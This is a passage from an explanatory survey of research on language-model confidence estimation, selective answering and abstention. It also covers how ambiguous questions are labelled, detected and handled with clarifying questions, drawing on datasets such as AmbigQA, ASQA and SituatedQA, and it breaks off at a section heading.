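Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, ran a close counterpart of the 2020 experiment. They used Gemma 2, an open language model with 2 billion parameters, and trained a probe on whether its answers were right. More than 99% of the training questions came from SQuAD. They then applied the probe to six other question sets with passages, including BioASQ and DROP. The model's accuracy was 81% on the familiar questions and 65% on the unfamiliar ones. The table gives the percentage of questions it could answer at each level of accuracy:

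| Confidence from | 90% accuracy, familiar | 90%, unfamiliar | 95%, familiar | 95%, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 85.5 | 39.1 | 62.1 | 20.7 |
| Average log probability | 71.8 | 1.5 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| Model grading its answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Part of the drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right on 65% of questions cannot answer more than 68% of them (65 / 0.95) at 95% accuracy. But the probe reached less than a third of that limit. The results for unfamiliar questions are optimistic, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the thresholds using the test questions. When they kept the probe's original threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%.

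The collapse of the log probability as a confidence measure is easy to miss in an overall ranking score, because it still ranked 76% of pairs correctly on the unfamiliar questions, compared with 80% on the familiar ones. High accuracy depends on the few answers at the top of the ranking, and too many of those were confident errors.

Stated confidence failed for a different reason. The model used only eight different values across 10,705 familiar questions, so a threshold could not separate its answers finely. The values were fairly well calibrated overall, but only because most were close to the model's average accuracy, so they did little to show which answers were more likely to be correct.

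The probe held up better here than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because all the new questions came with passages, as SQuAD's do. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that its probes worked reasonably well on new datasets from the same field but not consistently across fields, such as from factual questions to mathematics. Alves and Vermeersch left out semantic entropy because it requires several answers to each question, so their results do not show whether it would have beaten the probe.

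The most accurate confidence measure on familiar data may not be the best one elsewhere. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested systems that find names in financial text. The top probability from an encoder, a type of network that includes BERT, ranked 92% of pairs correctly on familiar text but only 62% to 63% on news and tweets. A measure based on a small language model's token probabilities ranked 80% correctly on familiar text, 69% on news and 72% on tweets.

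### When a model repeats the same mistake

Disagreement between a model's answers reveals uncertainty, but a model can be wrong without being uncertain. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that gave the same wrong answer to a question five times. The semantic entropy was zero, as it would be for five right answers.

Consistent wrong answers are common on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which many people hold false beliefs. A model can learn these beliefs from its training data and repeat them every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy ranked 58% of pairs correctly on TruthfulQA, while probes ranked 77% to 92% correctly. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and did not expect it to catch errors learned from false information.

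Asking a model to check its answer is also less reliable on such questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this with Qwen-7B. On ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, using the model's check instead of the average log probability raised coverage from 1% to 46% at a risk limit of 10%. On TruthfulQA, when the model answered 80% of the questions, the check reduced its error rate only from 44% to 40%. Using the answer's total log probability, which requires no extra query, gave an error rate of 37.5%.

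### Stated confidence in newer models

Commercial models often do not reveal their token probabilities, so users have to rely on what the model states. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. A quarter of them were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models gave a probability p with each answer, and the Brier score is the average of

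(p − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% each time scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the comparison with one hurried volunteer is only a rough guide. Five models did worse than random guessing with honestly stated confidence. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested. On the unknowable questions, the strong models mostly stated 25% confidence, which is right if they are only guessing.

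The calibration of models from late 2026 also varies widely. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) gave models the unusual task of naming the author of a text and asked them to state their confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time but stated an average confidence of 43%. Gemini 4 Argon was right 15% of the time and stated 22%, while GPT-6.1 Sol was closer, at 11% and 14%. The Claude models stated less confidence than their accuracy justified. Only 0.3% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 5.1% of DeepSeek's. The stated confidence of the best current models is therefore much more informative than the Gemma 2 results suggest, but models differ too much to assume this of a new one without testing it.

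Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate on questions unlike those it was trained on. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. On TriviaQA and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, these models were better calibrated than models trained to state their confidence only once. SimpleQA differed more from the training data.

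### A threshold or training to abstain

A developer can also train the model to decide when to abstain. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such training with applying a threshold to an ordinary model's answers. A fair comparison requires equal coverage. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right has a lower risk than one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

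TruthRL uses rewards to train a model to abstain. In a study of three open models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 84.3% of the questions the trained model declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. At the same coverage, the figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for one on token probabilities. TruthRL still had a lower risk, mainly because the training had also improved the model's answers.

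Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer accurately and then applied a threshold based on a probe. Their method's average risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The threshold also remained adjustable, whereas TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, so they had to refit the probe afterwards.

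## Questions with more than one right answer

A system can give a correct answer to a different question from the one the user meant. The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if the user means the US state. Each SQuAD question comes with a paragraph that usually makes the intended meaning clear, and Rajpurkar and colleagues called only 6.1% of the questions they inspected ambiguous. Ambiguity is much more common when questions come without a paragraph.

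### Where the ambiguity comes from

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, distinguish six main types of ambiguity:

| Left open | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | Any year |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The US or the UK broadcast |
| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 or 2014 version |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | Europe, the Western Front or one battle |
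| Shared name | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Several unrelated characters |
| Wording | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | A literal translation or the flower that symbolises the dead |

One question can be ambiguous in several ways. "Who was the president?" leaves out the country as well as the year.

### SQuAD questions without their paragraphs

SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote their questions with the paragraph in front of them, so they could leave out anything it made obvious. This became a problem when researchers reused the questions for open-domain question answering. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017), for example, the system had to answer SQuAD's development questions from all of English Wikipedia, without being given the original paragraphs.

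Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, checked 500 random SQuAD training questions by hand:

- 67.4% make sense on their own.
- 22.6% make sense only with the article's title, such as "What individual is the school named after?" from the article on Harvard University.
- 10% make sense only with the paragraph, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?"

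They also trained a reader to search a whole article. Its F1 was 80.2 when given the right paragraph and at best 72.4 when it had to choose among the article's paragraphs. Missing context explains only part of this drop, because the reader could also pick the wrong paragraph for a clear question.

Sometimes even the right paragraph doesn't contain enough information to answer a question. *Single-Sentence Reader* (2023) describes a SQuAD paragraph that mentions "the game" without naming it. The crowdworkers saw each article's paragraphs in order, so they knew that the game was Super Bowl 50. A reader model that gets only this paragraph can't identify the game, and can reasonably abstain if it has that option.

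Sentences lose information in the same way when a search system cuts them out of a page. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that they made sense alone and kept their meaning. One sentence began "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final", and its rewrite names the Croatia national football team and the FIFA World Cup. About 30% of the sentences needed no change, more than 60% needed small edits, and about 10% could not be fixed with such edits. The sample left out the first sentence of each page, which probably makes sense alone more often than later sentences do.

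The rewritten sentence about Croatia still contains "thus far". Choi and colleagues assumed that the time and place of reading stay the same, so their method restores missing names but does not add a missing date.

### How AmbigQA lists every answer

People who type a question into a search engine have no paragraph to rely on, and they often don't know enough about the subject to see what they need to specify. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) studied 14,042 such questions, all Google searches from NQ-Open, the open-domain version of Natural Questions. Crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found several, they rewrote the question for each one, changing as little as possible, so that only that answer was correct.

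"When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" sounds clear but has two right answers. According to Wikipedia, the film premiered at the Odeon Leicester Square on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. One rewritten question therefore asks about the Odeon and the other about cinemas in general.

The answer to a question about "the new" season of a television series changes every year. Workers rewrote such questions to refer to specific events, covering up to three of the most recent before 1 January 2018.

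Two workers searched separately for the answers to each development and test question. A third checked their work unless their answers were identical. Only one worker searched for the answers to each training question, and nobody checked that work.

The workers found more than one answer for 47% of the training questions, 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. Min and colleagues attribute the lower training figure to using only one worker per training question, since a single worker was more likely to miss an interpretation.

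The test figure is higher partly because of how NQ-Open was built. It includes a question only if at least one annotator found a short answer, and each test question had five annotators, while the other questions had one. If an annotator has a 50% chance of finding an answer to a question, that question has a 50% chance of qualifying for the development set but a 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% chance for the test set. The test set therefore contains more questions that divide annotators. The share of ambiguous questions also depends on how researchers choose the questions and how hard they look for other readings.

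In a sample of 100 questions, Min and colleagues found these sources of ambiguity, some of which overlapped:

- **Events (39%).** Meredith and Derek marry informally in season 5 of *Grey's Anatomy* and legally in season 7.
- **Properties (27%).** The second season of *Seven Deadly Sins* has 25 episodes, or 26 with a special.
- **Names (23%).** "Clay Matthews" can mean either of two American football players.
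- **Kind of answer (16%).** "Who sings" can ask for the group or its lead singer.
- **Time (13%).** The release date of "the new" *Family Guy* season depends on the year.
- **Two questions in one (3%).** One search asked for both the British prime minister and the viceroy during the Quit India movement.

### Scoring against several answers

In AmbigQA, a system returns m pairs, each consisting of a rewritten question and its answer, and the reference contains n pairs. Predicted pair i gets a score c(i). If its answer matches no reference answer, c(i) = 0. If it does match one, c(i) is the similarity between the predicted question and the reference question for that answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

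precision = Σ c(i) / m

recall = Σ c(i) / n

F1 combines the two in the same way as for SQuAD.

To score the answers alone, Min and colleagues set the similarity between questions to 1. To score the rewritten questions, they compare only the words added to or removed from the original. Suppose the original is "Who made the play the crucible?" and the reference changes "made" to "wrote". A system that adds "in 2012" instead gets zero, although its question is almost identical to the reference.

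The AmbigQA data also show how a single reference answer can make a correct answer look wrong. One question asks who played Kelly on *The Drew Carey Show*. NQ-Open accepts only Cynthia Watros. AmbigQA lists four actresses whose characters had Kelly or Kellie in their names: Watros, Jenny McCarthy, Brett Butler and Anna Gunn. A model answered "Brett Butler":

- On NQ-Open, the answer does not match the reference, so its exact match is 0.
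- On AmbigQA, precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/4, so F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4.

"Cynthia Watros" would also get 0.4 on AmbigQA, but full marks on NQ-Open. NQ-Open's choice is defensible, since Kelly appears to be the surname of Butler's character and most people who ask about "Kelly" probably mean a first name. AmbigQA treats all four readings as equally plausible, so a system gets no extra credit for choosing the most likely one.

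This problem may noticeably lower NQ-Open scores. In a hand-checked sample, the best AmbigQA system correctly answered 13 of the 20 single-answer questions (65%), while the best systems scored about 42% on NQ-Open as a whole. However, the sample is small, and ambiguous questions may also be harder for other reasons.

The table gives test F1 scores for four systems. The last two columns include only questions with several answers.

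| System | Answers | Answers, ambiguous | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the question before searching | 24.8 | 18.8 | 2.2 |
| Returns every span above a threshold | 32.3 | 24.8 | 5.5 |
| Writes a list of answers | 33.5 | 24.5 | 5.8 |
| Several list writers, with extra training | 35.9 | 26.0 | 6.3 |

The first system did worst because it judged which questions were ambiguous without reading any sources. It classified 67% of questions correctly as ambiguous or clear, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. It also invented interpretations. When asked where *Snow White and the Huntsman*, a 2012 film, was shot, it produced one question about filming in 2017 and another about the first season of a television series.

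The last system's extra training used NQ-Open questions with only one listed answer. Several models were given that answer and generated more. Any new answer that more than half of them generated was added to the training data.

Even this system usually gave too few answers. Of the 28 ambiguous questions in the hand-checked sample, it found all the answers to one and some of the answers to 20. For 15 of those 20, it gave just one answer. Rewriting the questions was also difficult, and the score for rewritten questions was only 19.2 on the development set even when the correct answers were supplied.

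Language models also struggle to cover every reading of an ambiguous question, even when each reading is spelled out. Su and Cardie took 575 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, with 2,460 rewritten versions, and put each version to GPT-4.1, an older model, without giving it any documents. It answered 55.0% of the versions correctly, but got every version right for only 21.4% of the original questions.

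### One answer that covers every reading

A list of answers doesn't explain why there are several. Someone who asks who ruled France in 1830 would probably want to know that there were two rulers because of a revolution. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) therefore collected longer answers to 6,316 ambiguous AmbigQA questions. Trained annotators received the rewritten questions, their short answers and relevant Wikipedia passages, and combined them into one explanation, on average 65 words long.

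The main score, DR, combines two measures. For the first, Disambig-F1, a reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 tries to answer each rewritten question from the long answer alone, and the score is its average F1. The second, ROUGE-L, measures how closely the wording follows an annotator's answer. The combined score is

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

Multiplying the two penalises an answer that does well on only one of them. The table shows development scores for T5, a language model from 2019, and for people:

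| Answer written by | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 from memory | 7.4 | 33.5 | 15.7 |
| T5 with five retrieved passages | 26.4 | 43.0 | 33.7 |
| T5 with the annotators' material | 59.2 | 46.6 | 52.5 |
| People who searched for themselves | 39.0 | 45.8 | 42.3 |
| People given the readings and passages | 77.4 | 49.4 | 61.8 |

Poor retrieval was only part of T5's problem. The five retrieved passages had a Disambig-F1 of about 45 before T5 summarised them, so T5 lost or garbled much of what they contained. In one answer about a mayoral election in St. Petersburg, Florida, it wrote that Rick Baker won in 2017 and then that Rick Kriseman defeated him that year.

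Disambig-F1 underestimates good answers. When Stelmakh and colleagues checked 45 questions themselves, they judged that the annotators' answers covered 94.3% of the interpretations. An answer with several names or dates gives the SQuAD reader several plausible spans to choose from, much like Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. Disambig-F1 still ranked the six sets of answers that Stelmakh and colleagues checked almost exactly as people did.

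A system can also ask the user which reading they mean. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question.

### Answers that depend on place and date

Questions are often ambiguous because they don't specify where or when the user is asking. Zhang and Choi (2021) found in *SituatedQA* that place or time affects the answer to roughly 16.5% of NQ-Open questions.

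Many questions in existing datasets have answers that depend on the date, because annotators gave the answer that was current at the time. Annotators could not agree on which place to assume when the answer depended on the place, and they often rejected such questions, so these are rare. Zhang and Choi made new place-dependent questions by deleting place names from NQ-Open questions, and crowdworkers supplied answers for other places. For example, "When was the last time states were created?" has the answer 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria.

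They tested a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and selects a span. It received each question alone, then with a phrase such as "in Tokyo" or "as of 2017", and finally with the phrase after further training on such questions. The table gives exact match scores:

| Correct for | Question alone | With place or date | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended place | 6.1 | 25.0 | 26.5 |
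| Any listed place | 22.6 | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| The intended date | 19.4 | 18.6 | 23.0 |
| Any listed date | 28.1 | 26.4 | 29.7 |

When Zhang and Choi answered the questions themselves, they scored only 34.0 on the place questions and 57.0 on the date questions. One reason is that exact match treats "July 5, 1945" and "5 July 1945" as different answers, and more than half of the place questions have answers that involve a time or date.

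When a question did not name a place, most of the system's answers that were correct for some place were correct for one other than the place intended. The system tended to assume the United States, scoring 23.8 when that was the intended place, 10.0 for India and 2.9 for rarely mentioned places. The first two figures come from only 42 and 20 questions, but the pattern suggests that this error mostly affects users outside the countries that dominate the training data.

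Adding a date raised the score from 14.2 to 18.5 on questions where the date marked the start of a new answer. On questions whose answer never changes, it lowered the score from 44.2 to 28.8, because the irrelevant date interfered with the system's answers. Further training brought the second score back up to 39.8.

### Disagreement over what counts as ambiguous

People often disagree about which questions are ambiguous, because a reader who tries hard enough can find a second meaning in almost any question. When the two AmbigQA workers searched separately, their answer lists matched with an F1 of only 60.8. Zhang and Choi discarded 11% of their questions because the votes were split or mostly "maybe". The votes were also split on "when were electric trains introduced", which can be about the world or about one country. Stelmakh and colleagues dropped 474 of 6,790 AmbigQA questions because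 their annotators doubted the listed readings, though some of those doubts may have been mistaken.

Datasets also differ in how much ambiguity they allow. AmbigQA's workers could skip a question that seemed too ambiguous, such as "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?" Asai and Choi counted very ambiguous questions as invalid. A vague question can therefore be labelled "ambiguous" in one dataset, marked "invalid" in another and left out of a third.

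Min and colleagues argue that people disagree less when they judge readings than when they have to find them. Checkers accepted both workers' answers for 76% of the questions. When the researchers reviewed 50 of the checked questions themselves, their answers matched the checkers' with an F1 of 89.0. In ASQA, people who searched for themselves covered only 52.7% of the listed readings, which supports the part of the argument about finding readings. But agreement after seeing someone else's list is weaker evidence than independent agreement, because a suggested reading is easy to accept.

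Zhang and Choi prefer to separate missing context from ambiguous meaning. People who hear a question about the current champion usually assume it refers to the present and to their own country, and they don't find it ambiguous. On this view, the question has only one meaning, but the system needs to know the user's situation to answer it.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, propose a narrower definition, under which a question is ambiguous only if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under a single reading. "Where is the Colosseum?" is then clear, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. Three rules merge compatible answers:

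- **Items on a list**, such as a film's various shooting locations.
- **Levels of detail**, such as the peak, state and country where the oldest bristlecone pine grows.
- **Aspects of one thing**, such as a band and its singer.

The last rule would remove much of the "kind of answer" category, which made up 16% of the AmbigQA sample.

Lee and colleagues sampled 2,000 AmbigQA questions, excluded 321 whose answers change over time, and applied this definition to the remaining 1,679. They relabelled 206 questions as unambiguous, about a third of those previously labelled ambiguous, and changed 15 from unambiguous to ambiguous. The results form part of QuireQA, a set of 4,703 questions that also includes 1,512 unclear or incomplete search queries, such as "what is the", and 996 open questions with many compatible answers, such as how to sleep well.

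They built a second test, AmbigTriviaQA, by having GPT-4o make trivia questions vaguer. For example, "Who directed Back to the Future?" became "Who directed that movie?" These questions are much more obviously incomplete than the Harry Potter search, so a system could recognise that they are ambiguous without knowing any of the possible answers.

Two of the researchers separately labelled 150 QuireQA questions and agreed on 88%. This is encouraging, but they applied their own definition, and 50 of the questions were unclear or incomplete queries, which are relatively easy to spot.

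The definition also requires judgment. Annotators merge two answers if one response could include both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. For example, QuireQA labels the question of when *The Simpsons* first aired as ambiguous. It first aired as a short in 1987 and as its own show in 1989, but a single sentence can give both dates truthfully, as ASQA's long answers do.

The narrow definition of ambiguity suits a system that has to decide whether to ask the user to clarify, because it has no need to ask whether they meant Rome or Italy. AmbigQA's broader answer lists are safer for scoring, because a list containing only "Rome" would mark a system wrong for answering "Italy".

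## Detecting ambiguity and asking for clarification

When a language model gives different answers to the same question, the question may have several readings, or the model may not know the answer. If the question has several readings, the system can ask the user which one they meant. If the model doesn't know the answer, a clarifying question wastes the user's time, and the system should search for the answer or abstain. Semantic entropy rises in both cases, so a system can't use it to decide whether to ask for clarification.

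### Splitting the doubt in two

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate the two causes by clarifying the question before answering it. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question, each with one reading. The answering model then answers each version several times. If C is the clarified version and Y is the answer,

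H(Y) = I(Y; C) + Σ P(c) × H(Y | c)

H(Y) is the entropy of all the answers pooled. The last term is the average entropy of the answers within each version, which is the uncertainty that remains after clarification. I(Y; C), the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on the version. It is high when different versions lead to different answers.

Take "Who played Annie?" again, with its 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Suppose the three films are equally likely and the model knows all three actresses. The pooled answers contain three names with a probability of 1/3 each, so the total entropy is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Once the question names the film, the model always gives the same name and no entropy is left. All 1.58 bits therefore come from the ambiguity. The table compares this with two other cases, with rounded figures:

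| Question | What the model knows | Total | Between readings | Within readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who played Annie?" | All three actresses | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| "Who played Annie in the 1999 film?" | Nothing, so it guesses evenly among three names | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| "Who played Annie?" | Two actresses, and it guesses between two other names for the third film | 1.92 | 1.58 | 0.33 |

The first two cases have the same total entropy, but a clarifying question would help only in the first.

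The split between ambiguity and lack of knowledge depends on the quality of the clarifications. If the model that generates them has information about only the 1982 film, the method detects no ambiguity. If a clarified question is still ambiguous, the method wrongly counts the remaining uncertainty as lack of knowledge.

### How well detection works

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-4 writing the clarifications and GPT-3.5 answering. In pairs of one ambiguous and one clear question, the entropy between readings identified the ambiguous one 71.7% of the time. Results were close to chance for semantic entropy (54.9%) and for asking the model for its confidence that the question was ambiguous (55.0%).

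The figure rose to 89.8% with clarifications written by AmbigQA's annotators. This is a ceiling more than a realistic target, because the annotators wrote clarifications only for questions they had already found ambiguous. The increase suggests that finding the possible interpretations is the hard part. On instructions that the researchers had made obviously ambiguous, the method reached 81.3% with clarifications from a language model.

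Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, also had little success in predicting ambiguity from a model's answers. Their best method classified 58% of AmbigQA questions correctly, while labelling every question ambiguous would have scored 53%. They were better at predicting whether an answer was right. They had Google's PaLM model write one reading of the question and then answer it, and repeated this ten times. The confidence score was the share of these answers that matched the one PaLM gave with randomness switched off.

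On AmbigQA, the score from repeated sampling ranked right answers above wrong ones 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the probability of the answer. On clear questions the two were about equal, at 83% and 84%. Repeated sampling therefore helped mainly when questions were ambiguous. A version of PaLM trained to follow instructions could answer 53% of AmbigQA questions at 80% accuracy using repeated sampling, but only 27% using the answer's probability.

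However, Cole and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched any listed reading, so a high score means that the answer is probably right for some users, but not necessarily for the one who asked. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report that current uncertainty measures become almost useless on ambiguous questions. The results may differ because Tomov's group considered how likely each valid answer is, a stricter standard than accepting any of them.

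Ambiguity can also be detected from the pattern of a model's answers. In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) gave a model a question with supporting documents and told it to list every plausible answer. They repeated this several times and counted how often each answer appeared. Several frequent answers suggest that the question is ambiguous, whereas many rare ones suggest that the model is making mistakes. They trained a random forest to recognise these patterns from six labelled examples, which they reshuffled into hundreds of training cases.

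With Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, the method was right on 64.6% of ASQA questions, 61.6% of questions about financial reports and 70.8% of questions about stories. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, the model was right on 50.8%, 53.6% and 47.0%, respectively.

The 64.6% accuracy on ASQA is weaker than it looks. The published precision and recall imply that about 57% of the questions were ambiguous, so a system that labelled every question ambiguous would have been right about 57% of the time. The method also needed documents known to contain the answers to reach 64.6%. With documents from a search, its accuracy fell to 58.6%, barely better than labelling every question ambiguous. Even with the right documents, it wrongly flagged more than half of the clear questions, so a system built on it would often ask for clarification it didn't need.

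Some of these apparent errors may be errors in the test. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) checked AmbigQA's labels by hand in *What Is a Clarification?* and found questions that its annotators had made ambiguous by changing them. For "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", the listed readings ask about different years, although only one version can be the latest. For "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?", the annotators had split a single request into two readings. A detector that correctly treats these questions as clear loses points.

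### Models that rarely ask

A model that can detect ambiguity may still not ask about it. In May 2026, Su and Cardie compared the two abilities in ten models, using their 575 ambiguous AmbigQA questions and 425 clear ones. They first told the models to answer the questions, then separately to judge whether each one was ambiguous. They ran both tasks with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages. Another model, GPT-5 nano, checked whether each answer included a clarifying question.

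The table shows six of the ten models. The first two columns give the percentage of ambiguous and clear questions that the model labelled correctly without passages. The other columns give the percentage of responses that included a clarifying question.

| Model | Ambiguous, labelled correctly | Clear, labelled correctly | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear | Asked, ambiguous, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
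| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 31.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous, GPT-4.1 identified about three-quarters of the ambiguous ones, but when told to answer them, it asked for clarification on only 0.3%. No model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of either the ambiguous or the clear questions. Without passages, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked for clarification on clear questions more often than the other models did, and more often than they themselves did on ambiguous questions, so their requests were not a response to ambiguity.

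Su and Cardie describe the models as knowing that a question is ambiguous but not showing it, though the models' ability to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones is limited. Most models labelled too many questions "ambiguous", and GPT-4.1 gave that label to more than half of the clear ones. When the scores on ambiguous and clear questions are averaged, the ten models get between 51% and 62%, where guessing would get 50%. A model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would therefore annoy many users whose questions were clear.

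When given passages, eight of the ten models asked for clarification of ambiguous questions even less often, and the other two had rarely asked without them. Several models also became less likely to call a question ambiguous. GPT-4o's score fell from 80.3% to 62.4% on ambiguous questions but rose from 38.1% to 64.2% on clear ones. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question is answerable, without checking whether other readings remain. This matters for chatbots that search before they answer, because a passage may cover only one reading.

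The experiment does not show how often current chatbots ask for clarification. The prompt told the models to answer, which probably discouraged questions, and none of the models was among the newest. The paper's text names Claude 3.5 models, but one of its tables lists Claude 4.5 versions, so it is unclear which produced the results. The classification also counted a response as a plain answer if it listed several readings or stated which one it assumed, so some responses without a question may still have addressed the ambiguity.

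### Ask, list, assume or abstain

A system that has detected ambiguity has several ways to respond:

| Response to "Who played Annie?" | Cost to the user |
|---|---|
| Ask which film | One more turn, even if the user meant the most obvious film |
| List the actress in each film | More to read, and more chances of an error |
| Answer for the likeliest film and name it | One more turn if the user meant another film |
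| Answer for the likeliest film without naming it | A wrong answer that the user may not notice |
| Abstain | No answer, although the system may know all three |

A clarifying question adds one turn for every user. If the most likely reading has probability p, answering that reading and naming the film adds an average of 1 − p turns. With three equally likely films, that is 0.67 turns, and listing the answer for each film adds none. For short factual questions with few readings, a list or a stated assumption is therefore usually better than a clarifying question.

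Asking for clarification makes more sense when a question has many readings, when each answer is long, or when a user could act on the wrong answer before noticing the system's assumption. A question about how to report foreign income on a tax return, for example, could have a different and lengthy answer for every country. To make the system's question easier to answer in such cases, Hou and colleagues propose letting the user choose from several clarified versions of the original question. In their tests, more versions covered more of the answers users might want, but a long menu is more work to read.

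Abstention is appropriate when the system doesn't know the answer under any reading.

### Rewarding a question by what follows

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. Annotators rank several possible next responses to a conversation, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that this discourages clarifying questions, because an answer that assumes the annotator's reading looks more complete than a question when the annotator never sees the better answer the question could lead to.

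They therefore judged a question by the answer that follows it:

1. The model produces several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, one for each correct answer in the dataset, reply to each clarifying question according to the reading they have in mind.
3. The model uses each reply to give a final answer.
4. Each response gets a score equal to the share of users who received the answer they expected. The direct answer gets a score in the same way.
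5. Training makes the model more likely to give the response with the higher score. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

If three users each have a different *Annie* film in mind, a direct answer is correct for one of them and scores 1/3. Asking "Which film do you mean?" scores 3/3 if the model can name the actress in all three films. If it can name only the actress in the 1982 film, asking also scores 1/3, and the method breaks the tie in favor of the direct answer. The method thus trains the model to ask only when the reply would help it answer more users correctly.

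Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,960 AmbigQA questions with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the F1 between the answers that the simulated users received and the reference answers:

| System | Turns by the model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
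| Always asks, also trained on ratings of the question alone | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, also trained on the final answers | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the final answers | 1.56–1.61 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging clarifying questions by the final answers they led to raised F1 by 4 to 6 points over judging the questions alone. Some of the benefit of asking may come from the simulated users. Always asking raised Llama 3's F1 from 31.2 to 42.9 even on questions that were already clear. GPT-4 played the users and saw the expected answer when it wrote each reply. The researchers rejected replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it, which a real user who doesn't know the answer can't do.

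Llama 2 did only slightly better than chance at deciding when to ask for clarification. It answered 44% of the questions directly and reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the same share of questions was chosen at random for direct answers. A separate classifier trained to decide when to ask agreed with AmbigQA's ambiguity labels more often than Llama 2 did (on 59.0% of questions, compared with 53.7%), but led to a slightly lower F1 of 23.9. Agreement with the labels is therefore a poor guide to whether a clarifying question will help.

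The training also limited the model to giving a single answer or asking a single clarifying question, so it could not learn to list the possible interpretations. Listing them would often have been better for the short factual questions in the test.

### Readings the model can answer

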